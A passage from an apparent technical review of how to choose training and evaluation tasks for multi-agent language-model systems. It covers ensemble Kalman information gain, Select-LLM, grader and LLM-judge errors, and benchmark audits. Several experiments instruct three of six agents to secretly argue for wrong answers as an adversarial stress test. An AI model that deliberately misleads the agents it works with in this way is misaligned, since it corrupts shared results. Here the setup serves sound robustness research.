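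The agents and their links make up the communication graph. Each possible link has an adjustable setting z, and the system includes the link in a rollout with probability sigmoid(z), the same curve used in the item response model. A link with a setting of 0 is present in half of all rollouts, one with a setting of 2 in 88%, and one with a setting of −2 in 12%. Six agents have 36 settings, arranged in a 6 × 6 table.

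The tuning algorithm is REINFORCE, a standard method for learning by trial and error. It samples a graph, runs the agents on a training task, scores the answer, and adjusts the settings so that high-scoring graphs become more likely. Yang and colleagues took this procedure and the agents' prompts from an earlier system, AgentPrune, and changed only the choice of training tasks.

Links between agents can help or harm, because they carry wrong answers as well as correct ones. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues analyse how correct and wrong outputs spread through sparse and dense graphs. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) reports that messages help only when agents contribute evidence the others lack. For some model and benchmark pairs, the gain from communication was no larger than sampling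 noise.

To make the links matter more, Yang and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in which they instructed three of the six agents to argue for a wrong answer, without telling the other three. In one graph tuned under these conditions, the honest agents no longer received messages from the misleading ones.

Other recent work saves rollouts by predicting which graphs will perform well. *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a graph step by step using a small model that predicts accuracy and cost, and *AgentTailor* estimates the value of each link without calling the language models. Choosing better training tasks could in principle be combined with a different tuning algorithm, but nobody has tested that with this method.

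### Scoring a task with an ensemble

If every graph passes a task, or every graph fails it, the task gives REINFORCE no information about which graphs are better. A task is learnable only if some link settings do reliably better on it than others. To look for such tasks, Yang and colleagues draw six random versions of the 36 settings, called an ensemble, and run each version once on a candidate task. They then estimate how far the task would shift the settings.

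They make the estimate with ensemble Kalman inversion. *Ensemble Kalman Methods for Inverse Problems* (Iglesias, Law and Stuart, 2012) proposed this method for inferring hidden quantities from measurements, such as inferring how easily water flows through the ground from measurements of underground water pressure. The method needs only inputs and outputs, which suits a group of language models because there is no practical way to compute how a small change in a link setting affects the final answer.

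The update for one link is

new z = z + K × (t − y), where K = C_zy/(C_yy + Γ).

Here z is the setting in one version, y is that version's score, and t is the target score (full marks). C_zy is the covariance between settings and scores across the ensemble, so it is positive if versions with higher settings tend to score better. C_yy is the variance of the scores, and Γ is the variance that the developer attributes to luck.

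Suppose a system has one adjustable link and the ensemble has four versions, with settings of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The versions with negative settings fail a task (score 0) and those with positive settings pass it (score 1). The target is 1 and Γ is 1/6. The covariance between settings and scores is 0.5 and the variance of the scores is 1/3, so K = 0.5/(1/3 + 1/6) = 1. Each failing version is one point short of the target, so its setting increases by 1, while the passing versions' settings don't change. The updated settings are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

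The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new settings from the old ones, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If both are treated as bell curves, it is

gain = ½ × [v₁/v₀ + (m₁ − m₀)²/v₀ − 1 + ln(v₀/v₁)],

where m₀ and v₀ are the mean and variance before the update, and m₁ and v₁ are those after it. In the example the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the variance falls from 5/6 to 1/6, which gives 0.55 nats. Other patterns of scores give less.

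| Scores at settings −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | Gain |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.55 nats |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.29 nats |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 nats |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 nats |
| all the same | 0 nats |

When all scores are equal, the covariance is zero and no setting changes. In one set of 50 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, half the questions had a gain of 0.01 nats or less. One of these was about the direction in which a transverse wave vibrates, and the six versions answered it almost identically. A law question about a state that bars people over 60 from running for office had the highest gain.

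With 36 links, Yang and colleagues calculate the gain for each link separately and add up the results. This ignores correlations between links, which six versions are too few to estimate. The shortcut seems harmless for ranking tasks. In a test with four adjustable links, where the full calculation was possible, the two methods agreed on eight or nine of the ten selected tasks.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a version scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On MMLU, the score is the logarithm of the probability the system gives the correct option, so the target is 0, the logarithm of 100%.

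### From a thousand tasks to ten

Six rollouts per task would be too many for a large pool, so Yang and colleagues first narrow the pool without running any tasks. They draw 1,000 tasks at random and convert the text of each into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. They then pick 50 of these tasks, starting with the most central one and each time adding the one farthest from those already chosen, much as Adaptive Random does.

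They expect this step to screen out unusual tasks that have a high gain but little relevance to the rest. The rule may instead favor them, since a task unlike any other is far from the ones already chosen. It guarantees variety, but it would probably also select a garbled task from a company's logs as one of the 50.

A surrogate model then reduces the number of tasks to run by predicting each task's gain from its embedding, which is first compressed from 384 numbers to two or three. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a range of uncertainty. On MMLU, the researchers measured the gain of ten random tasks. They then fitted the surrogate and used Thompson sampling to pick five more tasks to measure, and repeated this step until they had done it three times, for 25 tasks and 150 rollouts in total. On GSM8K, they measured 36 tasks. In both cases,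 they kept the ten tasks with the highest measured gains and used each twice in training.

This procedure found more than 80% of the tasks that measuring all 50 would have selected. On MMLU that is a real improvement over measuring 25 tasks at random, which would find half of them on average. On GSM8K, measuring 36 tasks at random would already find 72%.

The ten tasks with the highest individual gains can all shift the same links in the same way, which is the kind of redundancy BatchBALD was meant to fix. Yang and colleagues describe a version that scores a whole batch at once by replacing the single score in the update with a list of scores, one for each task. This needs no extra rollouts because batches can share them. If one candidate batch holds tasks 1 and 2 and another holds tasks 2 and 3, both use the same six rollouts on task 2, so the total is 18 rollouts instead of 24. With 50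 tasks, 300 rollouts are enough to score all of the about ten billion possible batches of ten.

They did not use this version in their main experiments. They also warn that it scores every batch using the same few versions of the settings, so an unlucky ensemble would distort all the comparisons at once.

Task selection happens only once in the experiments, before tuning. The tuned graph will have different weaknesses, so a second round of selection might pick different tasks. The method also assumes that one graph suits the whole pool. If law questions and mathematics problems needed different graphs, a developer would have to sort the tasks into groups and tune a graph for each.

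### Results on questions and mathematics

The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs. Most of the figures come from 10 to 23 runs. One set of random tasks had the same training budget as the chosen tasks. The other had a budget comparable to the combined budget for choosing and training, and Yang and colleagues report results for this set only in the experiments with misleading agents.

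| Benchmark | Misleading agents | No tuning | Random tasks, same training cost | Random tasks, comparable total cost | Chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | none | 79.64 ± 1.96 | 79.69 ± 2.19 | – | 80.38 ± 1.35 |
| GSM8K | none | 92.27 ± 0.54 | 92.78 ± 0.54 | – | 93.07 ± 0.28 |
| MMLU | three of six | 75.68 ± 2.10 | 76.87 ± 3.72 | 77.35 ± 2.64 | 78.32 ± 1.80 |
| GSM8K | three of six | 90.97 ± 1.32 | 92.90 ± 1.00 | 92.64 ± 0.71 | 93.83 ± 0.76 |

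The chosen tasks gave the highest average in all four experiments. With misleading agents, they beat random tasks that used a similar total number of tokens by 1.0 point on MMLU and 1.2 points on GSM8K. Using the larger token budget on random tasks barely helped on MMLU and did not help on GSM8K, which supports choosing tasks. However, choosing them took about seven times as many tokens as the training on MMLU, and the researchers do not identify the point at which the benefit begins to justify the extra tokens.

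These differences are small. The MMLU test set has 153 questions, so one point is about one and a half questions. With misleading agents and equal training cost, the 95% confidence interval for the gain over random tasks is −0.38 to 3.34 points on MMLU and 0.41 to 1.45 points on GSM8K, so only the GSM8K gain is statistically significant. Without misleading agents, neither gain is significant. All of these tests compare runs with equal training budgets, so they do not show whether the lead at comparable total cost could be due to chance.

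Choosing tasks improved the worst runs more than the average. On MMLU with misleading agents, the worst quarter of runs averaged 72.0% with random tasks and 76.3% with chosen ones, a significant difference. Without any tuning, the worst quarter averaged 73.4%, so an unlucky set of random tasks can leave the system worse than it was. This matters to a developer who tunes a system once and then deploys it.

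Yang and colleagues attribute much of the variation between runs to the choice of training tasks. Their figures support this only for the experiments with misleading agents. On MMLU with honest agents, the standard deviation is 1.96 points without tuning and 2.19 after tuning on random tasks. If the two sources of variation are independent, the tuning adds only about 1.0 point (√(2.19² − 1.96²)). With misleading agents, the same calculation gives 3.1 points.

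### Coding, longer tasks and larger groups

The next three benchmarks all included misleading agents. In HumanEval, the agents write short programs. In InterCode-SQL, they have up to five steps to query a database, and in ALFWorld, they have up to 30 steps to carry out household tasks in a simulated home. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Random tasks | Chosen tasks | Runs (random, chosen) |
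|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 77.8 ± 3.9 | 78.8 ± 4.4 | 10, 10 |
| InterCode-SQL | 51.5 ± 5.2 | 57.3 ± 4.2 | 11, 11 |
| ALFWorld | 45.0 ± 17.8 | 51.3 ± 14.4 | 5, 4 |

The 5.8-point gain on InterCode-SQL is the largest statistically significant gain in the study (p = 0.037) and the best evidence that the method can work on multi-step tasks. The ALFWorld result shows little about information gain. The pool held only 20 tasks, the embedding step reduced it to 12, and the method then chose ten, so the information gains decided only which two to leave out. Four or five runs are also too few for a significance test.

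Larger groups have many more links, with 100 settings for ten agents and 400 for 20, but Yang and colleagues used ensembles of only ten and 15 versions. On MMLU, with a third of the agents misleading, ten agents scored 77.3% with random tasks and 78.1% with chosen tasks, while 20 agents scored 78.4% and 80.9%. The 20-agent comparison used five runs of each kind. The untuned group of 20 scored 79.6%, so part of the gain comes from random tasks making the system worse.

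The study used small models that are far behind those of late 2026, and GPT-4.1-nano was no longer available by the time of one later test. With the newer GPT-5-nano, the system scored 86.4% on HumanEval after tuning on chosen tasks, 85.6% after tuning on random tasks and 85.8% without tuning.

### How much the choice of method matters

On MMLU with misleading agents, Yang and colleagues also tried other ways to choose ten tasks from 50, each with a budget of 150 rollouts. The best uses Fisher information, which here measures how strongly a task's score responds to each link setting. It requires the gradients that REINFORCE estimates. The method builds a batch one task at a time, adding the task that most increases the determinant of the combined Fisher information matrix, so it favours tasks that affect links differently from those already chosen.

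This method reached 78.59% and the ensemble method 78.32%, with a confidence interval for the difference of −2.17 to 1.53 points. Choosing tasks by the size of their gradients gave 77.02%, and choosing them by how far a short training run moved the settings gave 77.21%. None of these methods, including the ensemble method, had significantly higher average accuracy than choosing tasks at random.

The two leading methods can rank the same task very differently. In one run, the ensemble method ranked a virology question second and an econometrics question 28th, while the Fisher method ranked them 44th and first. If such different rankings lead to the same accuracy, many sets of ten tasks may be good enough. When some agents are misleading, the tuning algorithm mainly needs to learn to cut the links from those agents, and it may be able to learn this from any question they can spoil.

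Tests that removed parts of the ensemble method give another reason for caution. The full method scored 78.3%, compared with 76.9% for purely random tasks. Choosing randomly from the 50 preselected tasks scored 75.7%, and choosing by information gain from 50 random tasks scored 77.1%. The researchers conclude that information gain provides most of the improvement, but by itself it added only 0.25 points to the average, while the standard deviation between runs was two to four points. It did raise the worst result from 68.6% to 72.5%.

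### A pull towards success

An ordinary Bayesian update uses observed data, as when Iglesias and colleagues fit their hidden quantities to measurements. The formula for link settings uses the target score instead, although nobody has observed the system getting full marks. It therefore estimates which settings to favour, assuming the system succeeds.

That is reasonable for tuning, whose purpose is to make the system succeed. *Ensemble Kalman Inversion* (Kovachki and Stuart, 2018) similarly uses the method to train neural networks, by pulling their outputs towards the correct answers. But pursuing a goal and learning from evidence are different calculations. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (Hammoud, 2026) proves that they give the same result only under strict conditions, one of which is that the penalty for missing the goal must match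 the probability of a real observation.

The pull makes the gain lopsided. In the example with four versions, a task that only the version at 1 passes has a gain of 0.29 nats, while a task that only the version at −1 fails has a gain of 0.10. Preferring the harder task makes sense for tuning, because more versions need to change. Someone who wants to know how the link affects success has no reason to prefer it. If she averages the gain over success and failure, weighted by how often the versions pass and fail, both tasks have a gain of about 0.15 nats.

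### Exact only for straight lines and bell curves

The Kalman update is exact if the score is a linear function of the settings, the settings and the noise are normally distributed, and the ensemble is infinitely large. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and judge their method by the accuracy of the tuned systems, not by comparing its estimates of information gain with the true values.

Applying Bayes' rule to the four versions in the example, each with a starting probability of 25%, gives the exact gain. If every version would always repeat its score, a success rules out the two failing versions, and the gain is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. If positive settings pass 90% of the time and negative ones 10%, as on task A, the gain is 0.37 nats. The Kalman formula uses only the four scores and the assumed value of Γ, so it gives 0.55 nats in both cases, which is too low for the first and too high for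 the second.

The calculated gain can be zero for a link that matters if the link's effect is curved. For example, when the versions at −1 and 1 pass and the two in the middle fail, the link clearly matters, but its covariance with passing is zero. The same can happen when a link helps only if another link is also present. A larger ensemble would not solve this. *Analysis of the Ensemble and Polynomial Chaos Kalman Filters* (Ernst, Sprungk and Starkloff, 2015) proves that for nonlinear models the result generally differs from the true posterior even as the ensemble grows without limit. It advises caution in using such methods to measure uncertainty.

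The formula also shrinks the spread of the settings too much. According to *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), Burgers and colleagues proved in 1998 that the updated spread is correct only if each ensemble member gets its own copy of the measurement with random noise added. Iglesias and colleagues add this noise, but the formula for link settings compares every version with the same noise-free target. In the example, adding noise with a variance of 1/6 would raise the average variance of the updated settings from 1/6 to 1/3 and lower the gain from 0.55 to 0.31 nats. Much of this error probably cancels when the gains are used only to rank tasks.

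### Luck that looks like a learnable task

With one rollout per version, a chance pattern of scores can't be told apart from a real effect of the links. Every version passes a task like B half the time, whatever its settings, so the true gain is zero. But one time in eight, the passes and failures of the four versions in the example will split exactly by the sign of the setting, and the task will score 0.55 nats. Its average score over all 16 possible patterns is 0.13 nats. In a pool of 50 such tasks, about six would score 0.55.

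More links create more such coincidences. Across six versions, the correlation between a link's setting and an unrelated score has a typical size of 0.45, and the method adds up the gains of 36 links. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes the same problem in other fields, where chance correlations in a small ensemble reduce the spread of quantities unrelated to the measurement.

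The noise term is supposed to guard against this, but Yang and colleagues fix it at 0.1 for all tasks. Chance alone can give a pass-or-fail score a variance of 0.25, so 0.1 is too low whether it stands for a variance or a standard deviation. Scores vary by chance both because each rollout draws its links at random from the settings and because the language models then produce different text each time.

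The measured gains vary a lot. An economics question about demand for minivans had a gain of 91 nats in one run and 3.8 in another, and the econometrics question had 12 and 1.9. The law question at the top of its list had 3,804 nats. The spread of the 36 links only halved, so the bell-curve formula can produce that number only if the typical link moved by about 14 standard deviations. The gains are therefore useful at most for ranking questions.

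The ranking of tasks is more stable than the gains themselves. On average, about 75% of the ten tasks chosen with six versions were also chosen with 20 versions, compared with 20% expected from random choice. But if half of the 50 tasks have no gain, as in the set with the law question, choosing at random from the other half would give an overlap of 40%. A ranking by how much the scores vary would also be fairly stable, whether the variation came from the links or from chance. A better test would score the chosen tasks again with a fresh ensemble and check that the same links move in the same direction.

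### What evaluation would require

An evaluator could not use this method as it stands, because it requires rollouts before it can choose tasks. On MMLU, the 150 rollouts used to score candidates came from six differently connected systems, so they do not measure any single system. If she ran one system on 150 random tasks and it solved 60% of them, she could estimate its success rate with a standard error of about four percentage points. To make the method useful, she would need predictions that require no new rollouts.

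The unknown would also have to change, from link settings that the developer can alter to a property of a fixed system, such as its ability.

The evaluator would also have to drop the target and average the gain over success and failure. Yang and colleagues skip this average because their tasks come with reference answers, but an evaluator who has the reference answer still doesn't know whether the system will find it.

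With these changes, the calculation becomes the BALD score, which handles passes and failures exactly and doesn't need a Kalman update. The ensemble method would still be useful when a system has many unknown properties and its results are continuous scores, such as the share of a long task that it completes. Even then, it would need several rollouts per task to tell real differences from luck.

A reported success rate would still need to be corrected for the choice of tasks. A developer who tunes a system avoids this correction by testing the system on separate questions, but that requires additional rollouts.

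## Which labels must exist before tasks can be chosen

Papers on task selection use "label" to mean a task's reference answer or the outcome of a rollout, and sometimes the recorded outcomes of other systems. In active learning terms, Yang and colleagues already had the labels for their training tasks, because each task came with a reference answer. An evaluator testing a new agent system on SWE-bench Verified also has reference answers, but the label she pays for is the outcome of each rollout.

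| Meaning of "label" | Who pays for it | When the evaluator knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | usually whoever builds the benchmark | before any rollout, if she uses an existing benchmark |
| Outcome of the system under test | the evaluator | after the rollout and its grading |
| Earlier result | whoever tested the earlier system | before any rollout, if they published outcomes task by task |

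Reference answers seem effortless to an evaluator only because someone else has already done the work. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is about ten expert reviews for every task kept.

### Answers known, outcomes unknown

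Most agent benchmarks already have reference answers, but whether the system will pass each task is unknown. To compute a BALD score, the evaluator needs a model that predicts this, which usually requires earlier results. Ge and colleagues note that task-by-task results are not public for many major agent benchmarks. According to the survey by Ling and colleagues, one method, Active Evaluation Acquisition, needs many complete evaluations for training before it can use predicted scores to choose each next prompt.

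Reference answers can partly make up for missing earlier results, because a correct solution shows how much work a task takes. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) studied 45,769 repair tasks that one agent had attempted an average of 4.8 times each. It predicted the agent's success from 54 measurements of the correct patch, the code repository and the issue text. The predictions ranked a solved task above an unsolved one about 86% of the time. The best predictors were how scattered the correct edits were and how large the repository was.

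Because the data cover only one agent, these predictions show which tasks are hard, but not which ones separate strong systems from weak ones. An evaluator could use them as task difficulties in a model where every task has the same discrimination. She doesn't always need to grade the new system's rollouts. Johnson and Helm can predict its score from its traces alone if the earlier systems have both traces and scores.

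### When there is nothing to average over

The tuning study already had the reference answers, so it did not need to average over possible answers. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* calls this active sampling, where good selection reduces the amount of training, as opposed to active learning, where labels are missing and good selection reduces the amount of labelling.

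"Information gain" has two definitions, which can give different values for a single result. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a system is strong and considers learning from a recorded failure on task A. The failure would lower that probability to 68% and raise the entropy by 0.62 bits. *Unifying Approaches* defines the gain as the drop in entropy, which here is −0.62 bits. Yang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.53 bits here and can never be negative. Averaged over a pass and a fail, both definitions give 0.115 bits. When the results are already known, though, surprising examples rank low by the drop in entropy and high by divergence.

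Expected information gain has diminishing returns under the conditions described earlier, but the gain for known labels usually doesn't, so a greedy batch is also no longer guaranteed to reach 63% of the best batch's gain.

### Select-LLM: outputs known, answers unknown

Sometimes the outputs already exist but the reference answers still cost money. A company might have a dozen language models summarise 500 of its documents and then need an expert to write the reference summaries. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents Select-LLM, a method for this situation that chooses which queries to send to the expert so that a few reference answers are enough to find the best model.

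The target is the identity of the best model, meaning the one with the highest average score over all the queries. In the BALD formula, θ is now which model is best, x is a query and y is its reference answer. Each model j starts with the same probability Pⱼ of being the best. The method also needs a measure s of how similar two answers are, such as 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, or a score for shared wording. If model j is the best, the probability that r is the reference answer is assumed to be proportional to

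exp(s(r, answer of model j)/τ).

The setting τ controls how strongly one reference answer changes the probabilities. With τ = 1, a model whose answer matches exactly gains a factor of e (about 2.7) over a model whose answer doesn't match at all.

Computing the expected information gain would require a sum over every text that could be the reference answer. Durmazkeser and colleagues remove that sum in three steps:

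1. The gain contains terms of the form x log x, where x is the probability of a reference answer under one model divided by its average probability over all the models. Near x = 1 this is close to (x − 1) + ½(x − 1)². With that substitution, the gain becomes an average of squared differences between pairs of models.
2. They replace the exponential with a straight line, so the differences in probability become differences in similarity to the reference answer.
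3. They treat similarity as the inner product of two vectors of length 1, and assume that the possible reference answers are spread evenly in all directions. The average squared difference for two models is then proportional to 1 minus the similarity of their own answers, and the reference answer disappears from the formula.

What remains is a score for each query,

Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ Pₖ s(answer of model j, answer of model k),

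and the method picks the query with the lowest score. With exact matching, the score is the chance that two models drawn at random according to their probabilities give the same answer. For three equally likely models there are nine ordered pairs, including each model paired with itself.

| Answers of the three models | Matching pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| Split two to one | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |
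| All differ | 3 of 9 | 0.33 |

The method therefore starts with a query on which all three answers differ. If all the models agree, they are either all right or all wrong, so obtaining the reference answer would not help distinguish them.

As reference answers arrive, the method increasingly selects queries that separate the leading models. Suppose the first reference answer matches the answers of models 1 and 2 but not model 3. With τ = 1, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. A query on which models 1 and 2 agree and model 3 differs now scores 0.74. A query on which models 1 and 2 disagree and model 3 agrees with only one of them scores 0.51. The method chooses the second query over the first because its score is lower.

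Labelling the query with the most disagreement can be less useful than labelling one with partial disagreement. If three short answers all differ, all three may be wrong, and then the expert's label changes nothing. If a yes-or-no question splits the models two to one, one side must be right, so the label always distinguishes between them. The method also uses only one answer per model and assumes that every query is equally noisy. It therefore rates an ambiguous question that each model answers differently every time as highly as one that separates good models from bad. Picking the least predictable task led to a similar mistake with task B.

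### What Select-LLM saves

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets, including translation, summaries, mathematics and questions about images, with 8 to 31 models on each and 156 in total. For each dataset they drew between 200 and 1,000 queries, repeated this 1,000 times and recorded how many reference answers each method needed to find the best model. Select-LLM needed the fewest on every dataset. Compared with the best competing method, it needed 14.9% fewer on Russian–English translation and 81.8% fewer on one set of news summaries. On 17 datasets the best competitor was a simpler rule that selects queries with little agreement. It was never random choice, so the reduction compared with random choice was at least as large.

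Select-LLM can choose poorly when it has few reference answers. On GSM8K, Durmazkeser and colleagues compared methods using the number of reference answers with which Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of draws. In the worst 5% of draws, the model it chose scored at least 14.4% below the best one, compared with 2.0% to 2.6% for every other method, including random choice. This difference disappeared when there were enough reference answers to find the best model in 80% of draws. Someone who can get only a handful of reference answers might do better with a simpler rule.

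They also compared the final rule with the exact information gain, using artificial eight-bit answers so that all 256 possible reference answers could be listed. The two rankings of 100 queries had a correlation of at least 0.995. This supports the algebra, but the test used τ = 1. In the film review experiment τ was 0.1, so a single exact match multiplied a model's odds by about 22,000, whereas a linear approximation would give a factor of 11.

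To set τ before collecting any reference answers, the method uses a proxy score, the average similarity of each model's answers to all the models' answers. This assumes that the majority answer is roughly right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer, so the proxy can favour a model simply because the candidates include many similar models.

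Select-LLM needs every model's answer to every query before it can choose a query to annotate. Its experiments used answers already stored on public leaderboards, so the models didn't have to be run. Running twelve agent systems on SWE-bench Verified would take 6,000 rollouts and cost about $20,000 at the median price per task, and the tests that grade them already exist. Select-LLM reduces annotation but not rollouts, so it suits agent evaluation only when the outputs already exist and grading them needs an expert. One reference answer must also be enough to grade every system. That works for a translation, but two correct patches can look completely different.

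*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to queries that arrive one at a time. The method treats each model's answer in turn as the reference answer and calculates the variance of the models' losses. The chance of asking the expert is the largest of these variances multiplied by the remaining uncertainty about which model is best, on a scale from 0 to 1. With three equally likely models and exact matching, this chance is 0.22 both for a two-to-one split and for three different answers, so total disagreement does not make asking more likely. A lower limit that shrinks over time can raise the chance, unless the variance is zero. The paper reports needing up to 71.67% fewer annotations than competing methods. Here too, every model answers every query.

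A cheaper compromise is to have an inexpensive rater grade everything and send only some items to an expert. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for choosing those items. The savings depend on the size of the cheap rater's errors, how much the expert's grades vary, and whether the cheap rater is much less reliable on some items than on others. If its errors are spread evenly, they don't help in choosing which items to send to the expert.

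### New tasks with neither answers nor outcomes

A company that uses a language model to write 1,000 new tasks starts with no reference answers, outputs or earlier results. Choosing 50 tasks at this point would save the company from producing 950 reference answers and 950 rollouts. That is the largest possible saving, but the choice would be based on the least information.

Yang and colleagues note that if the tasks were new, their method would have to average over possible answers again, which gives the standard expected information gain. That average is only as good as the probabilities used to compute it. For repair tasks, the best predictors that Al-Haque and Johnson found came partly from the correct patch, which doesn't exist yet for a new task, though the repository's size is still available. Features of the issue text ranked among the top predictors only for tasks of medium difficulty.

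*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) predicts a question's difficulty from its content and can generate questions at a chosen difficulty. The paper warns that poor numerical representations of the text can give questions the wrong difficulty or content. Only rollouts can reveal such an error, so some tasks in the first batch should be chosen at random.

Reference answers may be wrong if a language model writes them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) observes that people cannot check every generated question and answer. If the system under test is better than the model that wrote the answers, some of its correct results will count as failures. An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by having experts write or check answers only for the chosen tasks.

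### When the grader is wrong

All of this assumes that the grades are correct. Grader errors do more damage when an evaluator chooses tasks than when she draws them at random, because the tasks a selection rule picks often have faulty graders. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) describes the same problem in training classifiers, where people tend to mislabel the examples whose predicted labels are least certain. The paper proposes maximising information gain under a limit on the expected label noise.

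OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how strong this effect can be. At least six software engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless it uses the same name. A random sample of 50 tasks from the whole benchmark would include about eight of these 82, compared with about 30 in a random sample of 50 from the 138 audited tasks.

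Earlier results helped the adaptive rule of Hofmann and colleagues avoid mislabelled questions, but memorisation can defeat this protection. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from Django's release notes. If newer systems remember such details and older ones don't, success on the task rises with general ability. An item response model will then give the broken task a high discrimination, and the adaptive rule will favour it.

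Graders also accept wrong results. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a repair to a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library. The function must handle missing values, but the tests only cover cases where both inputs have them, so an incorrect patch passed. The paper puts the resulting overestimate on SWE-bench Verified at 2.3%. The problem looks much larger in *SWE-ABS* (2026), which ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents and rejected 19.78% of them.

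A known error rate lowers a task's expected information gain. Suppose the tests for task A reject one correct repair in five. A strong system then passes 72% of the time instead of 90%, and a weak one 8% instead of 10%. The expected information gain falls from 0.531 to 0.342 bits. An evaluator who doesn't know about the fault still expects 0.531 bits, and after a failure she multiplies the odds in favour of "weak" by 9, when the correct factor is 3.3. A pass is still as strong evidence as before, because this fault never turns a failure into a pass.

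Each wrong rejection is a false alarm for someone searching for failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 recorded failures and found that 23 (15.3%) were due to the checker or a broken task. WebArena, for instance, failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts it was asked to find. Reading the trace of every failure before reporting it takes few resources compared with the rollout.

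### Finding bad reference answers

Earlier results can also reveal which reference answers are wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to almost 21,000 multiple-choice and preference questions. Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to choose the reference answer when it is correct, and less likely to choose it when it is wrong.

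The item response model used so far cannot represent this properly, because it assumes that a strong enough system always succeeds. It treats a wrong reference answer as high difficulty or low discrimination. Land and Bikel use a version with two more numbers per question,

p = c + (d − c) × sigmoid(a(θ − b)),

where c is the success chance of a very weak model, which may be guessing, and d is that of a very strong one. They fit each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag it if the second fit explains the answers better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong reference answer, judged by a panel of strong models. Ranking questions by low discrimination in the ordinary model gave 72.5%. Simply looking for questions on which the ten best models disagreed with the reference answer gave 91.5%.

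The method probably transfers only partly to agents. When a multiple-choice question has a wrong reference answer, a weak model can pick that answer by luck, so success falls as ability rises. This pattern doesn't appear on a broken repair task because weak agents don't pass it by luck. Its outcomes look the same as those of a task that is too hard for every agent, so someone has to read the tests to find out which of the 27 SWE-bench Verified tasks that no submission had solved are broken.

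Language models now do part of the task review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated reviewers, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken, while human engineers marked 249 as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) combined a review of each task's files with the failures of four agent configurations, and 642 tasks remained after repairs and removals. When tests change, results graded with the old tests no longer match the new outcomes. An evaluator should therefore regrade the stored outputs, which needs no new rollouts, before refitting her surrogate.

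### Language models as judges

When a task has no automatic test, a language model often grades the result, and its errors reduce the information gained from a rollout. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct results and 20% of incorrect ones. On task A, a strong system then passes 83% of the time and a weak one 27%, and the expected information gain drops from 0.531 to 0.243 bits. A rollout that cost several dollars then provides less than half the information it would with a reliable grader, which can outweigh the money saved on grading.

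The judge also biases the score. A system that solves 60% of tasks would get 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%, while one that solves 80% would get 76%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. If the evaluator knows both acceptance rates, she can undo this with

true rate = (judged rate − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2).

To estimate the acceptance rates, she needs a calibration set, a smaller group of results that people have also graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a corrected estimate of this general kind, with confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from the calibration set.

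*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparing two systems is riskier than scoring one, because the judge may not be equally accurate on both. Suppose two systems each solve 60% of tasks, but the judge shares the second system's mistakes and accepts 40% of its wrong results. The judge then scores the second system at 70%. Applying the correction from the first system changes this to 71%, so two equal systems appear 11 points apart. The correlated errors described above make this likely when the judge and one of the systems come from the same developer.

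Choosing tasks causes a similar problem. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong results on typical tasks but 40% on difficult ones, a calibration set of typical tasks gives the wrong correction for a batch of difficult ones. A system that solves 40% of that batch would have a judged rate of 60%, which the correction would lower only to 57%. The people who check the judge should therefore grade a random sample of each system's results on the chosen tasks.

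### Labels needed and costs saved

The table sorts the main methods by what must exist before the choice. The "Paid for afterwards" column covers only the chosen tasks.

| Method | Needed before choosing | Paid for afterwards | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | nothing | rollouts and grading | rollouts and grading |
| Category Partition | task descriptions | rollouts and grading | rollouts and grading |
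| Tasks of middling difficulty | pass rates of earlier systems | rollouts and grading | rollouts |
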